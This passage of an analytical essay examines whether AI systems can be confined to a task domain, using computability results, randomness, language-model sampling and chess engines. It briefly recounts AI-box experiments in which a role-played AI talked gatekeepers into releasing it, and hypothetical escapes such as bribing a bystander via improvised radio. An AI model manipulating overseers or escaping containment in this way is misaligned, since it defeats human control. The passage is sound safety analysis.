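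A question that falls outside the theorem can still be undecidable. Fox considers the property of having a given number of states and halting on every input. This property is not semantic, but a method that recognised it for machines of every size would solve the halting problem.

Fox applies this distinction to containment. Fox defines a contained machine as one that neither outputs classified information nor leaks it while working. Two machines can give identical outputs even though one briefly writes a secret on its tape, where an onlooker could read it, and then erases it. Containment in this sense depends on how a machine works, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox concludes, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that the decidability of containment is an open question.

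That conclusion is probably too generous, because the HaltHarm argument does not depend on Rice's theorem. If running T leaks nothing, a machine that runs T and then prints a secret is contained exactly when T never halts, so deciding containment would again decide halting.

Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, but bases this on five experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that could communicate only by text chat. In three of them, he persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out. Every message was a permitted output and the escape happened through the person reading it, so the experiments are evidence about outside effects and have little to do with whether an algorithm for deciding containment exists.

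### Building from proven parts

Even if there is no general way to check arbitrary programs, designers can build from parts they have already checked. Melo and colleagues propose a finite set of components with proven properties, plus ways of combining them that preserve those properties. This allows infinitely many combinations, all guaranteed to have the proven properties.

An ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so in principle someone could test the network on all of them. In practice there are too many to test, even for a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 bits and so about 10²³⁶ possible values.

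Filtering the output takes much less work. A judge function checks each output and either passes it or replaces it with a harmless default. For example, if a network is supposed to give a probability, a final step can force any number it produces into the range from 0 to 1. The guarantee holds whatever happens inside the network, but it depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

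Melo and colleagues argue that a loop can destroy the guarantee. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker, and since that might never happen, engineers also impose a maximum length. An agent runs this model in a loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again until it determines that the task is complete. The agent may therefore run forever even though each call to the model stops. The judge also approved only individual outputs, not the whole sequence. They recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

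Sequences of outputs are a more serious problem for confinement than failure to halt. One polite email is harmless, but a judge that checks emails one at a time would also approve the ten-thousandth copy. Failure to halt matters less because an output that never arrives cannot be a forbidden one. Halting also doesn't determine whether a program is confined, since a chess server can run forever and play only legal moves, and a program can wipe a disk and promptly stop.

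A program that halts on every input can still have undecidable properties, although Melo and colleagues sometimes suggest otherwise. Take a program that reads a whole number n, runs another program T for n steps, and prints something forbidden only if T has stopped by then. It always halts, but whether any input makes it print something forbidden depends on whether T ever halts, which is undecidable in general. Their claim holds only if the size of the input is also limited, as it is for their neural networks.

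Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking their behaviour is always decidable. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, and if it runs without new input, it must either stop or repeat a state within that many steps. Melo and colleagues reply that this helps very little, because a single megabit allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. They want designers to keep the number of states nearer 2⁸⁰.

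### An exactly known start

Chaos limits prediction because measurements are imperfect, but Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, found systems that even perfect measurement would not make predictable. He labelled points in a square with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A typical chaotic map, such as the doubling map, only shifts the sequence by one place at each step, so anyone who has the complete sequence can look up any later state.

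Moore's maps also rewrite a few digits near the middle, and those digits determine which way the row moves and how far. With this change, a map can imitate any Turing machine by storing the machine's tape and internal state in the row. The machine halts when the point lands in a particular block of the square. Whether a given point ever lands there is therefore undecidable, even if its position is known exactly. Sensitivity to small errors does not cause this undecidability, since nearby points in these systems typically separate more slowly than in ordinary chaos.

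Yet there is a one-line proof that the set of points labelled by rows of 0s and 1s is invariant. Each step turns one such row into another, so the orbit never leaves the set.

Moore's physical example was a particle bouncing off curved mirrors in three dimensions, and he doubted that much simpler systems could simulate a Turing machine. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, have since done so with one ball on a flat table with fixed walls. The ball's position along a line encodes the whole tape as the digits of a number in base three. Parabolic walls stretch or squeeze the paths to move the machine's reading head, and rippled walls send the ball down different corridors depending on whether the head is reading a 0 or a 1. The ball reaches a particular stretch of wall if and only if the machine halts.

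Nobody could build this table, since it needs infinitely many ever finer ripples and a ball with no width. In the mathematical model, no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the ball will reach the special stretch of wall. But the ball cannot leave the table from any starting point, because the walls reflect it.

The result would matter for confinement if the designers had forbidden that stretch of wall. Some starting points lead there, so the table would be unconfined if the designers allowed all of them. If they allowed only one, confinement would depend on whether one particular computation ever halts, and they might never find out. They would do better to put a wall across the corridor that leads there, which would ensure confinement for every starting point.

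### The fifth busy beaver

A game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962 shows most clearly how far the study of particular programs can go when no general method exists. The game involves all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, each started on a blank tape. Some run for ever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before halting. Anyone who knew S(n) could run one of these machines for that many steps and know that, if it was still going, it would never stop. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because it would solve the halting problem for these machines.

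The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that halts. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. In the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the game to illustrate how hard containment would be, and noted that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. They repeated this in 2021.

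The value turned out to be provable. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, mostly of people with no academic post, worked out whether each machine halts, for all 181,385,789 they needed to consider. Of those that halt, Marxen and Buntrock's machine runs the longest. The proof, finished in 2024, is written in Coq, a program that checks every logical step.

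Almost all their methods for showing that a machine never halts use an invariant set, which is a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and that includes the starting configuration but no halting one. A configuration consists of the tape, the head's position and the internal state. The automatic methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before settling into a repeating pattern, so nobody could have discovered that it never halts by watching it run.

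Machines with six states are already much harder to decide. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026) listed 1,314 undecided machines in January 2026, counting equivalent ones once, and the wiki listed 608 by 30 October. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. It halts only if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of it halting is less than one in 10²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but they have no proof that it won't, and they warn that such estimates have been wrong about other machines.

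For some particular programs, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle whether the program halts. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this within the theory. CSER's comparison with Pythagoras' theorem therefore does not apply to every program. CSER also thinks it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The 748-state machine did take deliberate effort, but nobody designed Antihydra, which people found while going through the list of six-state machines.

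Software designers have a large advantage over busy beaver researchers, who must determine whether every machine on their list halts. If designers can't prove what they need to about a design, they can discard it and write one that is easier to check.

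## What randomness can and cannot add

Busy beaver machines, the logistic map and Wolfram's automata always do the same thing from the same start. A program that draws random numbers can behave differently each time, so an observer who knows its code, input and starting state may still be unable to predict it. Nothing settles each draw in advance, but the program determines the options it draws from, so randomness does not let it do anything outside its job that its code did not already allow.

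The support of a probability distribution is the set of options it gives a probability above zero. For a fair die, the support is the numbers from one to six. A random draw picks one member of the support and adds no new ones. If a program draws random numbers, its behaviour set B contains everything in the support for every input and internal state it can reach. The program is confined if B lies inside the task domain D.

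A chess program that picks among the legal moves at random, with equal chances, is as hard to predict as a chess program can be, even for someone who knows its code. It plays terribly. It could play any brilliant game ever recorded, but with thirty legal moves at each turn, the chance of it matching a particular sequence of forty moves is about one in 10⁵⁹. It can never move a rook diagonally, because it chooses only from legal moves.

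Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that chess has no chance element apart from who moves first. Any other randomness in a game comes from the players. A relay machine he built in 1949 had a random element, so it could play different moves in the same position.

Giving a deterministic program a random source can still enlarge its behaviour set. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes a driver who will meet 35 stop signs and cannot remember what happened at earlier ones. Without randomness, the driver can only stop at every sign or drive through them all. With a device that selects "skip" one time in ten, the driver can produce any mixture, including the best plan in Icard's example, which is to stop 32 times and skip three. The driver still has only two options at each sign, but many more sequences are possible. This matters if D restricts sequences.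 For example, if D forbids skipping two signs in a row, giving the device to a driver who always stopped makes a violation possible.

Randomness does not add any behaviour that a deterministic program could not have. Icard cites a theorem from game theory which implies that, if there are finitely many possible inputs and computing costs don't matter, a random choice among deterministic programs can reproduce any randomised program. Every output the randomised program might produce is therefore an output of at least one of those deterministic programs. If they all stay within the task domain, the randomised program does too.

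### Ashby's chess player

In 1952 the psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He wanted to answer the objection, similar to one Turing drew from Lovelace, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby proposed using a random source to generate ways of playing and keeping those that produced good results, so the designer would not need to know any good strategies. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's papers, he concluded that a machine that uses information from its own experience can eventually show more "design" than its designer put in.

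In a 1956 essay in the same chapter, Ashby argued that producing answers is easy and selecting them is hard. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each can be any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. Ashby treated each molecule's turn to the left or right after a collision as a binary digit, and calculated that collisions in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. They produce false equations just as readily, but they cannot produce anything that needs a 51st symbol, because the code covers only 50.

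Ashby had also built a machine, the Homeostat, that worked this way. It had four linked boxes of components and four needles. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes until the needles settled there. Ashby did not know in advance which conditions would work, but he had supplied all the candidates, about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers.

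The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that the randomness was unnecessary, because a systematic search would do as well. If one strategy out of N is good, a systematic search finds it after about N/2 trials on average, while a random search that may repeat itself needs about N. Ashby's 1956 essay devotes many pages to ways to avoid blind search. One example has a thousand components with a hundred possible settings each. Trying every combination is hopeless, but a machine that can judge each component separately needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second.

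Later work mostly favours Bigelow and Wiesner. Icard reports that most researchers now believe randomness does not increase the range of problems computers can solve in a practical amount of time. Randomness also does not help an agent choose among fixed actions with known expected values, because the expected value of a random mixture is an average of the actions' values and cannot exceed the highest one.

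Randomness can help a machine with very little memory. Icard describes a machine that watches coin flips and guesses whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. It has only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic version starts with 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tail. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips but only 57% after 200, and after 500 it does little better than chance, because even the 99% coin has probably shown a tail by then. A version that switches back with a probability of about 3% after each head stays right at least 77% of the time, although it can still make only the same two guesses. Similarly, *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) presents a control problem that a simple random machine can solve but no deterministic machine with finite memory can.

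Whether a program could leave its task domain doesn't depend on who was right about chess. Ashby's machine and a systematic one would both search among ways of choosing legal moves. Either might find a strategy that astonished its designer, but it would still be a strategy for playing chess.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Chess has few legal moves at each turn, so it may be an unfairly easy case. Researchers in artificial life have tried a more open-ended approach, in which random changes alter the programs themselves.

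The best-known early experiment is Tierra, by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray explains that he wrote the first program by hand rather than starting from random code, using 80 instructions that made it copy itself. Random mutations then produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. Tens of thousands of types descended from that first program, including parasites that exploited other programs, programs immune to the parasites, and parasites that got round the immunity. Within a few hours, evolution also made the copying method up to 5.75 times as efficient.

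Ray wrote that the programs "can not escape because they run exclusively on a virtual computer". This computer was software with its own language of 32 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) said his most urgent reason for using it was that code evolving on a real machine might turn into viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. On the virtual computer, the programs were only data to the real machine, and no more of a threat than a text file. Ray wanted evolution to produce things he had not thought of, so he chose a safeguard that did not depend on predicting them.

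In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their simulator repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move two pointers, change or copy a byte, or loop. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Nobody rewarded copying, but in 40% of runs self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. When the team removed all randomness after the initial draw, this happened in about half the runs.

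Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mainly credited the programs' rewriting of one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised that view. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could recognise a single self-copying program before it spread, and used it to compare the soup with drawing 64-byte strings at random.

| Method | Programs tested per self-copier found |
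|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions on average | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful byte made more likely | 94,000 |

Random drawing with well-chosen odds was much better than the soup at finding self-copiers, although they still needed the soup's interactions to spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

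The table also shows how the support differs from the probabilities. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ strings of 64 bytes, so a rate of one in 29 million means more than 10¹⁴⁶ of them copy themselves. All of these were in the support from the beginning. The best set of odds made self-copiers about 300 times as common as with equal odds, but added no strings to the support.

An option can also have a nonzero probability and never turn up. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried the language SUBLEQ, in which the shortest self-copier they could write took 60 bytes. It fits in a 64-byte string, so a random draw could produce it, but no self-copier appeared in billions of executions.

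No program in any of these experiments left the simulated machine. In the main experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed the language's input and output channels, so programs could affect only one another. They also simulated the Z80, a real microprocessor, on which random code might try to write anywhere in memory. To prevent this, the simulator divided every address by 32, the combined length of the two programs, and used the remainder, so an attempt to write to address 1,000 changed byte 8. Every step turned two strings of fixed length into two strings of the same length, so the set of possible soups stayed the same whatever evolved.

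Unwanted behaviour can still occur inside the machine. If the researchers had wanted a soup free of self-copying programs, 40% of their runs would have left the task domain. The simulator's limits would not have prevented this, because the simulator permits every possible string.

### Rare outputs and repeated runs

Language models are in a similar position, because the set of texts they can produce is far larger than the set anyone wants. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

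pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how much the draw favours the highest scores. An exponential is never zero, so every token and every string up to the maximum length has some chance of being drawn. In practice, rounding can turn the smallest probabilities into zero, and many services discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Even so, a model that a company uses only to translate recipes may have insults and computer commands in its support. If D contains only translated recipes, such a model is not confined.

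Most of that support will never appear. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a one in a thousand chance of coming next, the chance of the whole sentence is one in 10⁶⁰. What matters in practice is the total probability of all the outputs outside the domain. Suppose that this is p for each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such output in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

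For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Runs | Chance of at least one off-task output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an off-task output on each run, a tester who runs it a thousand times will probably see nothing wrong, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such output. A service that runs it 100,000 times should expect about ten. A chess program that picks at random from the legal moves has no chance of making an illegal move, however many games it plays.

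The calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk, but the risk may depend on the prompt, the text the user supplies. If one prompt in 10,000 always leads to an off-task output and the rest never do, 100,000 different prompts will still produce about ten off-task outputs, while 100,000 runs of a single harmless prompt will produce none.

### Making a model repeatable

At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the token with the highest score. This removes the randomness from token selection, but the same prompt can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992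 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The variation came from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs, and all the text after it may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the text, and that small early differences can lead to different chains of reasoning.

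Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. With 80 possible answers, an observer's uncertainty about the next one had been at most 6.3 bits, and the change reduced it to zero for anyone who had seen one answer.

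The change did not alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It made the answer about Feynman repeatable but put no new limit on what the model would write in response to other prompts. A temperature of zero does shrink the behaviour set, because each prompt now has one possible reply instead of a vast number. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, and some of these are instructions to repeat whatever sentence the user supplies. A prompt that leads to an off-task reply now does so every time, which also makes such replies easier to cause deliberately.

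Repeatability still helps a tester reproduce and study a failure. A prompt that passes once will also keep passing as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. If a service accepted only a few hundred fixed prompts, a tester could run each one once and know whether any reply fell outside the domain. If the model instead sampled its replies and could produce nearly any string, no number of passing runs could rule out a reply outside the domain.

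## Programs that are unpredictable because they are more skilled

A strong chess program can be hard to predict even without random numbers, because it plays the best move it can find and weaker players can't tell which move that is. This kind of unpredictability grows with skill, and skill seems to be what a program would need to leave its domain.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from a reference site on AI safety, states more generally that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

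If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make the same moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, must therefore be unable to predict some of its moves.

### Sure of the result but not of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves. Murray Campbell, one of the team, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the 1997 version searched 100 to 200 million positions per second, usually six to eight pairs of moves ahead, and chose a move using the values of those positions. The programmers could therefore expect it to beat almost anybody, without knowing which moves it would win with. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's exact actions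 and more sure of their final result as the program becomes more skilled.

Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences). A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way his friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

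Confidence about who will win also depends on the size of the gap in skill. Kasparov was about as good as Deep Blue, and Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of their 1997 match, even going into the last game. Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½.

Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to distinguish skill from unpredictability. At each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If you know nothing about chess and give twenty legal moves 5% each, you have about 4.3 bits of uncertainty about either program's next move, but you should still expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

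If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that you missed, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one chosen at random, so you should expect to win sooner.

Kasparov may have mistaken a glitch for skill. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue's 44th move puzzled him, and according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, he put it down to "superior intelligence". The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's account that a glitch stopped the computer from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov won that game but supposedly played too cautiously afterwards. Whether the move came from skill or a glitch, it was legal: a rook moved four squares down a file.

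### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends Vinge's principle to superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
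2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is, so the supposition is false.

The weak point is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a program must be as smart as it is. Deep Blue began its games from a library of openings that grandmasters had helped to choose. Anyone with a copy of the library could have predicted the opening moves without being able to play chess. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can likewise predict all its moves by running the copy first.

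Arbital's version of the principle avoids this difficulty by covering only prediction "without machine aid". In a comment under the page, a reader points out that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's computations on paper. The 1997 match allowed each player two hours for the first forty moves, an average of three minutes a move, in which Deep Blue could search at least 18 billion positions. A person who checked one position per second without sleeping would need about 570 years to predict a single move. The principle therefore holds in practice, but speed may be the only thing the predictor lacks.

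Yampolskiy's proof also treats "smart" as a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against this because there are many possible goals and environments, and any way of combining them into one score would be arbitrary. A person who could predict every chess move of a superintelligence would equal it at chess but perhaps at nothing else, which is consistent with the definition. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person can predict the superintelligence's decisions in every domain.

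A weaker conclusion still holds despite these objections. If a system outperforms everyone at everything, nobody can predict all its decisions in time and without help, but people could still predict many of them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four chess grandmasters puzzles based on ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. At first, the share of puzzles in which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move ranged from 0% to 38%. After they studied its solutions to similar puzzles, the range was 42% to 58%. They became much better at predicting a stronger player's moves without becoming as strong themselves. The researchers had picked ideas that were likely to be new to people, so agreement in ordinary positions is probably higher.

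Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. In chess, surprise cannot keep growing this way without limit, because an observer who thinks all legal moves are equally likely is equally surprised by any of them, whether a beginner or Deep Blue plays it.

### Predicting a property of every action

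The proof fails if the prediction is about a property of the move rather than the move itself. A person could accurately predict that a superintelligent chess program will make a legal move without being able to choose the same move, so there is no contradiction. Every option is legal, so this prediction takes no insight into which option is best.

Researchers have tried to make this kind of reasoning exact for AI systems that design their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper by two of its AI safety researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. An agent can't predict a smarter successor in detail, because it would then already be as smart, so it must judge the successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed models in which agents do this with formal proofs. These proofs describe the successor's actions only in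 general statements, such as "whatever action it takes, this condition will hold". The proof that the logistic map stays between 0 and 1 has the same form. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random prediction remains possible and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He says the developers of Deep Blue and other game-playing systems could predict only that each system would try to win "using any actions available to it". But they could also have predicted that it would use only those actions, which for a chess program are the legal moves.

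He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still aim for "Safer AI". To reach this conclusion from the proof, he needs a reason why failing to predict each action makes a system unsafe. His reason is that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe. This is a serious worry about a system that can take those paths, because someone who knows only the destination may not foresee the damage on the way. But the argument gives no reason to think that every system can take them, and in chess, every path from the opening position to checkmate consists of legal moves.

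A year later, in *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepted that programmers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and called such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". A check that a program outputs only legal moves doesn't depend on how well it plays, so the same method could work for a superhuman chess program. Yampolskiy's main concern in that paper is a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because a check of its current code may reveal little about later versions.

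In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, only whether the outcomes fall inside some target set. But they argue that even this can't be predicted with certainty for a highly intelligent system, because no such system can be certain how it will decide before it has weighed its reasons. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system's decisions would keep it inside the target set, the system could run the algorithm on itself and know the answer before weighing its reasons. They conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

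This argument assumes that the decision could go either way. A diner who is still choosing between pasta and ratatouille can already be certain that they won't eat a dish the kitchen cannot make. Likewise, a chess program could contain a proof that its next move will be legal and still have to search for the move. The argument therefore applies only to systems whose deliberation could take them outside the target set, and such systems are not confined to it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the argument does not rule out high-probability predictions, since people often make those about themselves.

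The argument is more persuasive about goals. In one example, a robot learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but once it has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground. Anyone who relied on Vingean uncertainty to predict this robot would have been confident of the wrong result. A guarantee based on the list of available actions is more reliable here, because a chess program that had learned to lose would still make only legal moves.

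### Strategies nobody thought of

A system is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives superior intelligence as the classic cause, but a less competent system can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. In the strong form, the system uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see why an air conditioner's design would work.

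The term "uncontainable" is misleading, because it describes a limit on what observers can imagine and implies nothing about whether a program can get out of a computer. It also applies only relative to a domain. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* points out that everyone can contain every agent, in this sense, at formal tic-tac-toe, so no agent is uncontainable in every domain. A novice playing chess against a phone knows that the program will not knock over the board, even though they cannot foresee its moves and may not understand them afterwards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

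Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* gives two conditions for a domain to be "rich" relative to human intelligence. Its possibilities must be too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules must not let people easily prove that some event will never happen. Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, fails the second condition and so is not a rich domain. It has far too many possibilities to search, but its rules make it easy to show that a player will never have more than nine queens, one from the start and one for each of eight pawns.

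Tic-tac-toe is too small to meet the condition about size. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and people can learn perfect play in an afternoon. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat someone who knows the basic strategy.

According to Arbital, however, every game and every computer is part of the extremely complicated real world, so the human is safe only as long as the opponent cannot use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky likewise distinguishes "logical" chess, where the rules are the only laws of physics, from real-world chess, where a player might bribe or drug the opponent or move the pieces when nobody is looking.

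The point is correct about the world, but a particular program can win that way only if something it can do has a physical effect outside the game and it can control that effect well enough to use it. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of throwing a pebble on Earth, which changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon, but apparently not in any way that an AI could exploit.

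The program's selection method must also be able to find the route outside the game and prefer it. A tic-tac-toe program that lists the empty squares and scores the resulting boards never evaluates sending a radio signal, because that isn't on its list. Its scoring also doesn't account for an opponent who could be bribed. A search that tests real hardware may find physical effects that nobody intended, as when an evolutionary algorithm produced a circuit that worked as a radio. A program could also affect something outside the game by accident, but its skill at the game would not be the cause.

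More skill at the same kind of search does not enable a program to leave its task domain. Between the two matches with Kasparov, IBM roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed and enabled its chips to recognise more patterns on the board. These changes helped it beat the world champion but, like the learning in Samuel's checkers program, added no new kind of move.

The reply is much stronger against a system that models people and machines, can send them messages or commands, and ranks outcomes beyond the board. Arbital applies it mainly to superintelligences of that sort. Even for them, LessWrong leaves open whether designers could restrict the channels so tightly that the remaining options are "too small and flat" to include anything interesting.

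## How a narrow system stays in its domain

A chess engine gains no new kinds of move as it becomes more skilled, because of how programmers build it. AlphaZero is a good example because its designers gave it only the rules of chess, and it learned strategy through training. It is a narrow system, meaning one built or trained for one kind of task, with inputs and outputs specific to that task. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe each of its parts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

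### From a board to a move

AlphaZero receives the chessboard as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, or 7,616 numbers in all. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions. Six show the player's own pieces, with one grid for each type, six show the opponent's pieces, and two record repeated positions. Seven more grids give the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Apart from the moves on the board, the input contains nothing about the opponent, the room or the computer. Someone would have to add an input and retrain the network for the program to respond to any of these.

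A neural network turns these numbers into an estimate of the game's result and a score for each of 4,672 moves. The list pairs each of the 64 squares a piece can start from with 73 ways to move it. Fifty-six are straight-line moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight are knight moves, and nine promote a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook. Many entries can never be used, such as those that would take a piece off the board. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the guide to an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, describes a list of fewer than 1,900 moves.

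Each score is a number at a certain place on the list, and it stands for a move because other code treats that place as a move. Training can change every score, but it can't make the list longer. For AlphaZero to send an email, someone would have to add an entry to the list and write code that sends an email when the program selects that entry.

The program then applies a mask, which sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

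p′ₐ = mₐpₐ / Σ_b m_b p_b.

Here pₐ is the network's probability for move a, and mₐ is 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it isn't. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so the mask sets the other 4,652 entries to zero. The program could play an illegal move only if someone removed the mask or changed the rules it uses.

Next comes a search through possible continuations. The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

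Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result found beyond that branch so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the branch, N_total is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few visits. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. AlphaZero did this 800 times per move in training. The search can plan only chess moves, because the rules of chess are the only thing it can simulate. To plan a bribe, it would need a model of how people respond to money.

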